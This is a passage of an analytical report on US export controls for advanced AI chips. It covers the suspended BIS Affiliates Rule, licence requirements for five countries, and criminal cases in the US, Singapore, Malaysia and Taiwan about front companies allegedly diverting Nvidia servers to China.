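If the seller sees Cedar's 30% stake in Elm but can't identify who holds another 20%, it has to stop, because the unknown holder might also be on the list. This requirement applies only when the seller can see at least one listed owner, so it doesn't arise if nominees hold both Cedar's and Dogwood's shares.

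BIS tries to deal with complete concealment through *strict liability*, which means that a seller can be liable for an unlicensed sale even if it didn't know who owned the buyer. What the seller knew affects only the size of the penalty. This weakens the incentive CNAS described for sellers to remain ignorant, because ignorance isn't a complete defence. But strict liability deters sellers less when the buyer's ownership is unlikely to be discovered, and a seller may reasonably think the chance of discovery is small.

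### Six weeks in force

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025, and BIS published it the next day. At the end of October, the United States and China agreed a trade truce. On 1 November, the White House announced a one-year suspension of the rule, which began on 10 November, according to The National Law Review (2026). The rule had been in force for 42 days. It never took practical effect for some sales, because BIS included a 60-day grace period for certain shipments to allied countries and certain joint ventures.

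In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would continue for two more months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on 9 November, then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The rule will return when the suspension ends unless BIS acts again. Until then, under the legally distinct standard, Entity List restrictions don't apply to a listed company's foreign subsidiary unless BIS has named it.

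BIS added very few companies to the Entity List during the suspension. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that BIS had gone ten months without an addition, the longest gap in 18 years. BIS next added companies in November, when it listed the seven in the Megaspeed case. Its last additions before that were in October 2025, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. So for about a year, BIS neither extended listings to subsidiaries automatically nor added subsidiaries by name.

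### Objections over cost and bargaining

Exporters' main practical objection is that checking ownership takes much more work than searching a list. Under the Affiliates Rule, the government's public screening list would no longer include every restricted company, so a buyer could be restricted without appearing on it. Private companies often don't publish their shareholders, and ownership can change after a seller has checked it.

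BIS acknowledged the extra work but replied that exporters should already be doing it. The Treasury's 50% rule requires the same kind of analysis, and commercial vendors sell the results. This answer is good on method, but the Treasury's rule concerns people and companies under financial sanctions, and the Entity List has more than 3,000 names of its own. A company that has checked its customers for sanctioned owners still has to check them for Entity List owners.

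BIS expected the rule to produce 245 more licence applications and 35 more appeals a year. At its figures of 29.4 minutes for an application and 15 hours for an appeal, that comes to about 645 hours a year for all exporters together. This estimate doesn't settle the argument because it covers only filing the forms. It leaves out the time sellers would spend researching customers who turn out to have no listed owner, which is probably most of the burden.

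The rule's official page, the Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), lists only 29 public comments. BIS said in its November 2026 extension that it hadn't considered the comments when deciding on the extension but would consider them in later rulemaking.

Another objection is that a security rule shouldn't be used as leverage in trade negotiations. If diversion through subsidiaries is dangerous enough to justify the Affiliates Rule, it is hard to see why it would be less dangerous during a trade truce. The National Law Review expects the rule to remain a negotiating tool, which makes it difficult for companies to know when they will have to comply. A listed company can also use the delay to rearrange its shareholdings before the rule returns.

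Defenders of the suspension can point out that, in return, China suspended the export controls on rare earth minerals that it had announced in October 2025. The headquarters test also stayed in force, so selling advanced AI chips to Chinese-owned subsidiaries without a licence remained illegal. Some companies are preparing despite the suspension. A former BIS official cited in the National Law Review said that major companies were updating their contracts ahead of 10 January.

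These replies would be more convincing if BIS had kept adding companies by name. Six current and former officials told The New York Times that the Commerce Department had become reluctant to pursue cases involving China or Nvidia. A White House official responded that the administration had enacted the most rigorous export control regime in modern history. The November 2026 controls partly support that claim, but the record of listings in the year before them is evidence against it.

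### Licences for five countries

The licence requirement that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced on 19 November 2026 depends much less on whether the seller can find a Chinese owner. BIS chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal.

Suppose Alder again claims to belong to an independent investment company. Even if a server maker believes this, it now has to apply for a licence, so the lie no longer keeps the sale out of BIS's records.

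Ownership can still affect the decision. BIS will review applications for the five countries case by case, considering how well each country's export controls work and how far its government cooperates on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. If BIS knew that Alder belonged to Cedar, it would apply a presumption of denial to the most powerful chips, under the policy that A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes. Alder therefore has as much reason as before to hide its parent, and BIS may have to rely on the server maker's information alone. But the review lets BIS ask questions before the chips leave and compare applications from companies that claim to be unconnected.

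The exception for American recipients also raises the question of ownership. According to BIS's summary, a recipient qualifies if either its headquarters or its ultimate parent is in the United States. A company with its head office in California and a parent in China would seem to meet the first condition. The older headquarters test would still require a licence because of the Chinese parent, but only a seller or official who had identified that parent would know to apply it. The exception requires monthly reports that name the ultimate parent, so a false answer would at least give BIS something to check.

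Buyers can also operate from countries outside the five, and in many of these a seller still needs a licence only if it finds a restricted owner, user or use. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, and BIS has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls. But shell companies are quick to set up, so a new one based in another country could be ordering chips well before officials notice the pattern.

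## What US criminal cases show about front companies

A company can have accurate ownership papers and false shipping papers. Between November 2025 and October 2026, US prosecutors announced four cases in which companies allegedly acted as *fronts*, buying AI chips in their own names for customers in China. A front may be a shell company or a working business with staff and other customers.

The table gives the prosecutors' account of each case, though some names come only from press reports. Only the guilty pleas in the bottom row are admissions.

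| | Janford Realtor | Operation Gatekeeper | Super Micro co-founder | Greg Lui of Earthmade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2023 to November 2025 | October 2024 to May 2025 | From about October 2023 into 2025 | 2023 to 2024 |
| Declared buyer | Janford, a Florida company with a real-estate name | Customers in the US, or in countries that needed no licence | "Company-1" in Southeast Asia (OBON of Bangkok, according to Bloomberg) | Customers in Malaysia and Singapore |
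| Alleged real buyer | Unnamed buyers in China | Buyers in mainland China and Hong Kong | Unnamed customers in China (Bloomberg named Alibaba, which denies any link) | Buyers in China, including the government |
| Route | US, then Malaysia and Thailand, then China | US warehouses, then mainland China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | US, then Taiwan, then Southeast Asia, then China | Los Angeles area, then Malaysia and Singapore, then China |
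| Value | 400 A100 chips exported; $3.89 million in payments from China | At least $160 million of chips, including attempted exports | About $2.5 billion of servers bought; at least $510 million diverted | More than $300 million of servers |
| What exposed it, as far as prosecutors have said | Investigators stopped two further exports | Officials detained equipment and seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash | Messages between participants; warehouse camera footage | Bank records and emails |
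| Status | Four men charged, November 2025 | Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty, October 2025, with Hsu's sentencing set for February 2026; Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong charged and in custody, December 2025 | Willy Sun pleaded guilty, October 2026; Wally Liaw pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027; Steven Chang at large | Lui arrested and arraigned, October 2026 |

### Fronts inside the United States

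US prosecutors say Janford Realtor of Tampa never took part in a property deal, according to *US accuses four of smuggling advanced Nvidia chips to China* (The Straits Times). They allege that three men found customers in China, who ordered through Janford, and that a fourth, Brian Raymond, obtained the chips through his own US company. The group allegedly exported 400 Nvidia A100 chips between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two more exports, which *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) identifies as ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and a batch of 50 H200s. Janford received $3.89 million from China, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026).

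Any seller should question an estate agent's order for data-centre chips. But if the charge against Raymond is right, the supplier was part of the scheme, so its customer checks were worthless. The sale to Janford was domestic, so it wouldn't normally have needed an export licence. Nvidia responded to the charges by saying that even small sales of its older products on the secondary market face strict scrutiny, but if prosecutors are right, that scrutiny didn't stop 400 chips.

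In Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation led from Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The local US attorney called Hao Global "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources", Dennis reports. Yet it bought H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them abroad as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in transfers from China.

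The same operation led to charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Prosecutors allege that Gong's associates obtained chips through *straw purchasers*, who buy in their own name for someone else, and that his workers replaced Nvidia's labels with an invented brand. Yuan ran a Virginia company owned by a large Beijing technology group. He allegedly helped a Hong Kong logistics firm get the mislabelled goods inspected and discussed a cover story after officials detained some equipment.

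The customs declaration failed here because the exporter writes it. An official who reads "computer parts" on the form can't tell what is in the box unless somebody opens it. The seller's record also failed, because it named an American customer who had apparently placed a genuine order.

The Justice Department says Gatekeeper's chips went from US warehouses to mainland China, Hong Kong and other unnamed places, which doesn't fit Dennis's description of all four cases as following one route through Southeast Asia. The November 2026 licence requirements might have complicated the other three schemes, but would have done little to stop chips that left Texas or New York under a false description.

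### A customer that passed inspection

In the largest case, prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, co-founder and board member of the Californian server maker Super Micro; Steven Chang, its Taiwan manager; and Willy Sun, a broker. Super Micro itself is not a defendant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang told executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", which servers to order. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user so that Super Micro would approve the orders.

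Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department's release gives no total for what reached China, although press accounts often treat the $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods. The release's firmest figure for servers that went to China is at least $510 million between late April and mid-May 2025.

Other controls failed besides Super Micro's internal approval. In August 2025 its compliance team visited a warehouse and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say that the team saw non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. In December 2025 Sun allegedly helped set up replicas again for a US Commerce Department inspection. He also made false statements to an officer during the visit, according to the indictment summarised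 in The Straits Times' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Warehouse cameras had filmed the preparations.

These checks relied on counting boxes and labels, which the people being inspected controlled. Errors in one document tended to come with errors in the others, because the orders and end-user records allegedly came from the people running the scheme, some of whom worked for the seller.

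Super Micro has said that the alleged conduct broke its policies and compliance controls, CFO Dive reports. In August 2026 it added that its current senior leaders hadn't known about the scheme, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). This defence is consistent with the charges, in which the company's compliance staff are among the people deceived. It is less reassuring about the controls, because a salesperson who wants a deal approved will often know more about the customer than the compliance officer does.

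The court papers don't name Company-1. *US probes Nvidia chip smuggling via Thailand; Alibaba denies links* (Cygnus, 2026) says Bloomberg identified it as OBON, a company in Bangkok, and named Alibaba as one of the final customers. Reuters couldn't independently verify Bloomberg's report. Prosecutors haven't charged Alibaba, which says it has had no business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers.

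### Servers with a valid destination

Greg Lui owned Earthmade Computer, a technology company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that he and others gave server manufacturers false papers naming users in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight forwarders send the servers on to China. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* explains that sales to those two countries needed no licence at the time. BIS therefore had no application to review.

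In one order, Lui bought 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, and the packing list showed a shipment to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of his alleged partners emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*. If the email is genuine and accurate, the Malaysian official had better information about where the servers went than the US export file contained.

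The 27 servers make up only about 2.5% of the alleged $300 million. Bank records cover more of it. Prosecutors say that Earthmade received over $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies in Malaysia. Shipping companies normally earn money by moving other people's goods, so such large payments for hardware warranted questions. The payments suggest that someone other than the declared customers was paying, but they don't by themselves prove that the servers went to China.

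### Whether ownership data would have helped

A complete and accurate share register would probably not have stopped any of these schemes. Hsu owned Hao Global and Lui owned Earthmade, so a seller who looked up either company would have correctly found an owner in the United States. Prosecutors haven't alleged that the Chinese customers owned Janford or Company-1 either. The customers paid the front companies, or paid brokers who used them.

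The Affiliates Rule would also have made little difference, because prosecutors don't claim that listed parties owned any of these fronts. Yuan's employer was an American subsidiary openly owned by a Chinese company, but the allegation against him concerns what he did for the logistics firm.

Other information would have been more useful. A check on Janford's business would have found no property sales. Payment records showed money from China going to Janford and Hao Global, although sellers and BIS don't routinely see a buyer's bank account. The manufacturer could have contacted the users named for Earthmade's orders, using contact details it had found itself. Company-1 was allegedly part of the scheme, so only a test of whether the servers worked, or a signal from the chips, could have exposed the replicas.

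Seller checks sometimes work on their own. Gerut describes a case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, whom US authorities accuse of inventing buyers in Thailand. In October 2023 English allegedly placed a $170 million order for 750 servers, 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. One company's compliance controls stopped the purchase, and an order for another 500 servers also failed. The would-be buyers had allegedly faked the end-user certificates, as in the other schemes, but Gerut's account gives no sign that they had help from anyone at the seller.

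Ownership matters much more in some other transactions, but these tend not to lead to smuggling charges. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, points out that Chinese firms operating in the United States can buy these chips freely. Its *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) argues that Congress should limit such purchases wherever the firm is. The question of whether to limit purchases also applies to Aivres, Inspur's American subsidiary. An ownership register would identify the parent company in these cases, but the sale may still be legal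 under current law.

### What charges and pleas establish

A criminal complaint is an investigator's sworn account of an offence. An indictment carries more weight because a grand jury has found probable cause for the charge, though the jury normally hears only the prosecution's side. Neither proves that the events happened. Their details can still be good evidence when they come from bank transfers, photographs or messages that a court can examine, and they are much more specific than most press accounts of smuggling.

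A guilty plea binds only the person who makes it, so Hsu's plea establishes that he and Hao Global smuggled controlled chips, but not that Yuan or Gong did. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. A conspiracy needs at least two people, so his plea is strong evidence that somebody else took part, but a jury would still have to decide whether Liaw did. EconoTimes reports that Sun's plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. His cooperation could strengthen the case against Liaw, although Liaw's lawyers can argue that Sun has a reason to please prosecutors before his sentencing on 8 September 2027.

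Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that Liaw was free on a $5 million bond and due to stand trial on 2 November 2026. By 1 December, EconoTimes was reporting a court date of 3 May 2027. Delays like this are common, but they leave the biggest claims untested for longer. EconoTimes also reports, without naming the case, that a judge excluded key evidence in one of five chip prosecutions, so evidence that looks strong in a press release may never reach a jury.

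Court files give the least information about who wanted the chips. Prosecutors usually avoid naming companies that they haven't charged, so the Super Micro papers refer to "Company-1" and to unnamed customers in China. The files also don't always show how a case began. The Justice Department's releases on Gatekeeper and Super Micro list plenty of evidence but don't identify the first clue, which could have been a bank report, an informant, a suspicious customs form or a complaint from a competitor. This makes it hard to tell whether any part of the tracking regime prompted the investigations.

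### Schemes that never reach court

Prosecutions cover only the schemes that investigators found and could take to court, so they are a biased sample that probably overrepresents crude schemes.

Suppose there are 100 schemes. Sixty use false paperwork, and 40 use layers of companies to hide a Chinese owner. If investigators catch one in five of the paperwork schemes and one in 40 of the ownership schemes, they catch 12 and 1:

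60 × 1/5 = 12, and 40 × 1/40 = 1.

Paperwork schemes would then make up 12 of the 13 cases in court, or 92%, although they were only 60% of all schemes. These numbers are invented, but court cases could plausibly overrepresent paperwork schemes in this way. Seizing a shipment can expose a false customs form because the form doesn't match the contents, while a company with a hidden owner may fill in every form correctly. So the absence of hidden Chinese owners from these four cases is weak evidence that such owners are rare.

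Prosecutors also need a defendant they can reach and evidence of intent. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large, and Lui's alleged partners haven't been identified publicly. People in China who arrange purchases may never appear in a US court. Only wilful violations are crimes, so a careless seller who made no incriminating remark is more likely to face a civil penalty or no penalty. Messages and emails feature heavily in these cases partly because cases without them are harder to bring.

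The number of cases also doesn't show how much smuggling there is. Six investigations could mean that officials caught six of eight schemes, or six of 600. Dennis totals the sums in the four cases at about $974 million. That figure combines diverted servers, attempted exports and, for Janford, payments received, and it counts only a few weeks of the Super Micro case. It is therefore not an estimate of the whole trade, or even a complete or consistent total for the four schemes.

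### Seventeen defendants

On 17 November 2026, the U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice said that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. The figures appear in the Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE ON MEGASPEED* (2026), which is about a separate investigation.

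The statement doesn't list the investigations, but six publicly reported cases add up to 17 defendants. Janford has four; Gatekeeper has four if Hao Global counts as one; Super Micro has three; the Zheng, Kelly and English case has three; and Earthmade has one. The last two would be Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, owners of the Californian company ALX Solutions, whom prosecutors charged in August 2025. The total counts everyone charged, whether or not they were convicted. If this list is right, the 17 include people who have pleaded not guilty and a man whom US authorities haven't caught.

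The two departments call this an "extremely strong track record", and some evidence supports them. Investigators stopped two of Janford's four exports and seized more than $50 million in chips and cash in Gatekeeper. Hsu pleaded guilty within five months of the end of his scheme. FDD, which wants tighter rules, also calls the Super Micro indictment a major success for federal law enforcement, though it considers the same case a failure by industry to police itself.

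The departments also cite an eighteenfold rise in financial penalties since the Biden administration, but that figure covers all export control cases. Gerut reports nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China in the year to May 2026. Of this, $252 million came from one penalty against Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. Fines of that size can change how a large company behaves, but they do little to deter a front like Hao Global, which had almost nothing to lose.

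Prison is a more serious threat to the people who run fronts. The most serious export charges carry up to 20 years, but actual sentences may be much shorter. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips. One case can't show what other defendants will receive, and Sun's sentencing in 2027 will be a better guide to how courts treat a scheme as large as prosecutors allege.

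Critics can argue that these prosecutions came too late. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, and prosecutors announced charges 29 months later, in March 2026. That was ten months after the weeks in which $510 million of servers reportedly went to China. Lui's alleged exports ended in 2024, at least 21 months before his arrest. Prosecution may deter other smugglers, but after delays this long, a buyer in China could already have used the chips for most of their competitive life.

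On this evidence, enforcement can punish schemes and sometimes interrupt them, but it can't be relied on to stop chips in time. More staff might shorten the delay. Congress has given BIS another $44 million, and the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for the 2027 financial year, which Gerut says would double the workforce for export controls. But David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates who handles such investigations, told her that most cases take years to develop. Some schemes now under investigation may not lead to charges until near the end of the decade, so a rising count of defendants in 2026 reflects smuggling in 2023 to 2025 more than current smuggling.

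## What cases in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan show about intermediary countries

Greg Lui's case went to a US court because he ran his company from the Los Angeles area. A reseller in Singapore is harder for US prosecutors to reach, and it can break US export rules without breaking Singapore's.

Suppose that Alder, the invented Singapore company, has no Chinese owner and buys its servers in 2024. The seller can lawfully ship them to Southeast Asia without a licence. If Alder later resells them to a buyer in Shenzhen without a licence, it breaks US reexport rules. But the officers at the port enforce their own country's laws, so they can hold the shipment or arrest Alder's director only if the resale, or something Alder did to arrange it, is also an offence under those laws. Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan have each relied on a different local offence.

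### Singapore's own rules

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act controls exports of military goods and "dual-use" goods, which have civilian uses but could also help someone build weapons of mass destruction, according to Feroz's *Updates to Singapore’s Strategic Trade Controls* (2025). The act follows multilateral regimes, in which groups of states agree on what to control, whereas the US imposed its limits on AI chips unilaterally. Tan See Leng, then a trade minister, told Parliament in February 2025 that Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce unilateral controls, as CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties* reports. He added that companies should take them into account where they apply.

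The government's position can be defended on practical grounds, though a critic could say it lets Singapore profit from the trade while another country pays to police it. A port that enforced every foreign government's controls would have to enforce China's as well as America's, and the two sometimes conflict.

Singapore does punish traders for dishonesty. They must fill in import, export and transshipment permits accurately and keep records for at least five years, according to The Business Times' *Firms transhipping through Singapore must declare the true country of origin*. A June 2025 customs circular stressed the country of origin, which determines US tariffs. For AI chips, the final destination matters more, but even an accurate permit may show only the next stop.

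Lying to a supplier is more serious because it can be prosecuted as fraud by false representation. That offence carries up to 20 years in prison, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three men to be charged for fraud by false representation* (2025). Singapore's main AI chip case is based on it.

### Aperia, Superphi and NJ Global

Police and customs officers raided several premises in February 2025 and arrested nine people. On 27 February prosecutors charged three of them: Alan Wei, chief executive of the Aperia Group, a Singapore technology business; Aaron Woon, its head of sales; and Li Ming, who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. Fortune reported soon afterwards that the transactions were worth about $390 million.

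K Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs minister, said that the case began with an anonymous tip and that no foreign government had asked for it, Gao and Hawkins reported. If he is right, an informant prompted the case, rather than any licence, declaration or register. Press accounts often trace it instead to a US inquiry into whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had obtained restricted chips through Singapore.

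The charges grew over the next 17 months. In April 2026 prosecutors charged Jenny Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer, with conspiring to deceive Dell's Singapore branch. By July, Wei, Lim and Woon were accused of telling Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. Li is separately accused of telling Super Micro twice in November 2023 that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life, and that the company would keep the servers and lease them out.

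Police allege that Lim and Woon each received about S$1.2 million in their personal accounts, about S$1 million of it from crime, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026). Police have also blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million. Wei allegedly used more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds to buy it, according to Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026), which also reports that his lawyer called the charges misguided. None of the four had entered a plea by early July, according to The Standard's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud*.

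The November 2026 charges concern the next buyers in the chain, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, which bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* explains that prosecutors have accused the two companies of money laundering, but not of lying to suppliers. Both companies allegedly had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia International's fraud. NJ Global faces 35 charges and Superphi six, one for each transaction. Shi Bingzhe, a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global, faces 41 charges for allegedly consenting to the purchases. His lawyer said in court that Shi was cooperating with the investigation, according to Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*.

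Prosecutors don't need to establish where the servers are now to prove either set of charges. To prove the fraud, they have to show that the defendants dishonestly named an Aperia company as the end user. If Aperia International resold 917 of the servers, that is strong evidence that it wasn't the end user, whether the servers then went to Malaysia, went to China or stayed in Singapore. This makes the case much easier to bring in Singapore than a diversion case would be.

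It also means the court could convict every defendant without deciding whether any server reached China, or even whether the servers contained restricted chips. Officials say only that they may contain Nvidia chips. Fakti puts the value of the 917 servers at more than $100 million, an average of at least $109,000 each. Lui allegedly paid about $281,000 each for his H100 servers, so if the true total is close to $100 million, some of the 917 may have held fewer or weaker chips. Adding Fakti's figure to Fortune's $390 million could count the same servers twice.

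The offence also applies only if someone lies. If a supplier never asks who the end user is, a buyer can resell the servers without deceiving anyone. Singapore's ability to prosecute therefore depends on private companies choosing to ask, which they do under pressure from US rules.

The "leaner" chip register that Grunewald and Fist proposed would cover only transfers of more than 100 items, but the 41 purchases averaged about 22 servers. If each server counts as one item, at most eight of the purchases could have passed that threshold, since nine purchases of 101 servers would leave only eight servers for the other 32. At least 33 purchases would have gone unreported, although they were part of a sale of more than 900 servers.

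### Why the counts differ

News reports give different numbers of defendants, mainly because prosecutors added them in stages.

| Date | People charged so far | Companies charged so far | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2025 | 3 | 0 | Wei, Woon and Li |
| 2 April 2026 | 4 | 0 | Lim |
| July 2026 | 4 | 4 | Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech, Aperia Cloud Services (II) and Luxuriate Your Life |
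| 13 November 2026 | 5 | 6 | Shi, Superphi and NJ Global |

The Ministry of Home Affairs put the total at four people and four companies on 12 November, according to CNA's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore* (2026). The police and CNA say Shi was charged on 13 November, bringing the total to five people and six companies. The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* dates Shi's charges to 12 November and names five people but only the four earlier companies.

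Larger numbers refer to earlier stages of the investigation. Police arrested nine people in the February 2025 raids. They were investigating 22 people and companies in all, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). Those 22 were under suspicion, and some may never be charged.

### Malaysia's permit

The servers in the Aperia case went from Singapore to Malaysia. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that he didn't know whether they had stayed there. Portfolio's *Nvidia-botrány* (2025) reports that the next day Malaysia's trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, told a television interviewer that his government didn't know where they were. He also said that companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google imported servers of this kind, and that he had no information about misuse in Malaysian data centres. In December 2026 his successor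 admitted that the government didn't know who was importing the chips, which suggests that this reassurance had little basis.

Malaysia then took a different course from Singapore. According to Human Resources Online, its ministry had described the country as neutral on unilateral sanctions and had advised companies to respect other countries' controls to avoid being sanctioned themselves. Fortune reports that Zafrul said Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips. Malaysia introduced its trade permit for US-origin AI chips in July 2025.

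This makes it an offence in Malaysia, unlike in Singapore, to move the chips themselves without a permit. An exporter can therefore break the law even if it has told its supplier the truth.

News reports differ on what Malaysia requires of exporters. Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026) describes a duty to notify the Strategic Trade Secretariat, part of the trade ministry, at least 30 days before a shipment. The duty applies if the exporter knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone may use the chips for "restricted activities" under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. Reuters reports that re-exporting the servers seized in 2026 would have required a permit, and doesn't mention what the exporter knew. A freight forwarder who avoided asking questions might have a defence if the duty depends on suspicion, but would have none if a permit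 is required regardless.

Customs officers made the first large seizure under the new rules on 5 June 2026, in a warehouse in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport. They found 72 servers worth RM52.9 million. Someone had flown them in as "computer components" and planned to send them on to another Asian country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. On 15 October officers found another 30 servers in the same zone, labelled "electronic components". The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* puts their value at RM49.5 million. Officials suspected that the same network was behind both shipments.

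The airport's customs director linked at least five cases to that network, with seizures of more than RM100 million in total. The June and October seizures add up to RM102.4 million, so the other cases were probably small, unless her total was a rough figure. The October servers were worth about RM1.65 million each, more than twice the RM735,000 for each June server. Newer chips, or more chips per server, would explain the difference, but officials haven't named the models.

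The seizures are good evidence that smugglers were using the airport after the permit rule took effect, and that officers could catch some of them by opening boxes. They are weaker evidence about China, because officials haven't said which country the servers came from or were going to. It is also unclear whether the rule deters anyone. If the same network was responsible, losing 72 servers in June didn't stop it from trying again four months later. Police and customs had reported no arrests by 28 October, according to AviationPros' *Malaysian Airport Customs Seize $12.1 Million in Suspected Smuggled AI Chips*, although customs had questioned companies that handled the shipments.

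The false description was the weak point of both schemes, as it was in some of the American cases. An accurately described shipment with a plausible destination would be harder for the permit system to catch, because an official would have to judge whether the foreign buyer was genuine.

Malaysia expects to introduce a data-centre bill in 2027 at the earliest, which is meant to cover chips that stay in the country. Once a developer disclosed how many GPUs a site would hold, inspectors could check the site against that number. The bill would not cover servers like those at the airport, which were passing through a free zone and may never have been bound for a Malaysian data centre.

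### Taiwan's indictment

In Taiwan, the alleged scheme began closer to the manufacturer. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted a group that included managers at the Taiwan branches of international companies, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). One defendant worked for Nvidia in Taiwan and two for Super Micro.

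Focus Taiwan's headline lists eight people charged, while most foreign reports list nine. The breakdown in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) probably explains the difference. Eight people face charges of breach of trust and document forgery, and the ninth faces separate charges over money allegedly siphoned from a distributor.

Prosecutors allege that the group produced false papers to show that 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips would stay in Taiwan. Seventy-four of them reached their buyers by way of China, Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong. Customs later stopped the other 56, which had been declared for export to Japan. Those 56 were 43% of the servers, a high share for a smuggling case.

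The case of the 56 servers shows how comparing documents might reveal false paperwork. According to the sale papers, the servers would stay in Taiwan permanently, but the export declaration listed Japan as their destination. Anyone holding both documents would have known that one was false, without having to identify the final buyer. But the supplier normally keeps the sale papers, while customs keeps the declaration. It isn't publicly known whether such a comparison led officers to the shipment.

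The charges resemble Singapore's more than Malaysia's. Although prosecutors describe the exports as illegal, the main charges are forgery and breach of trust, meaning the betrayal of the defendants' employers or clients. These offences suit a case with insiders at the supplier, but would be of little use against an independent company that bought servers honestly and later decided to resell them to China.

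### What each government sees and passes on

| | Singapore | Malaysia | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main offence in use | Fraud on the supplier, and laundering of the proceeds | Moving US-origin AI chips in breach of the Strategic Trade Act | Breach of trust and forgery |
| Who sees the goods | Singapore Customs, through permits | Customs, through declarations and inspections | Customs, through export declarations |
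| Who sees the deal behind them | Police, if suppliers hand over their records | The Strategic Trade Secretariat, if the exporter applies for a permit or gives notice | Prosecutors, once they have opened a case |
| What goes to the United States | Help with American checks in Singapore; a system for sharing information is under discussion | The trade ministry says that it cooperates with US officials, without details | Not public |

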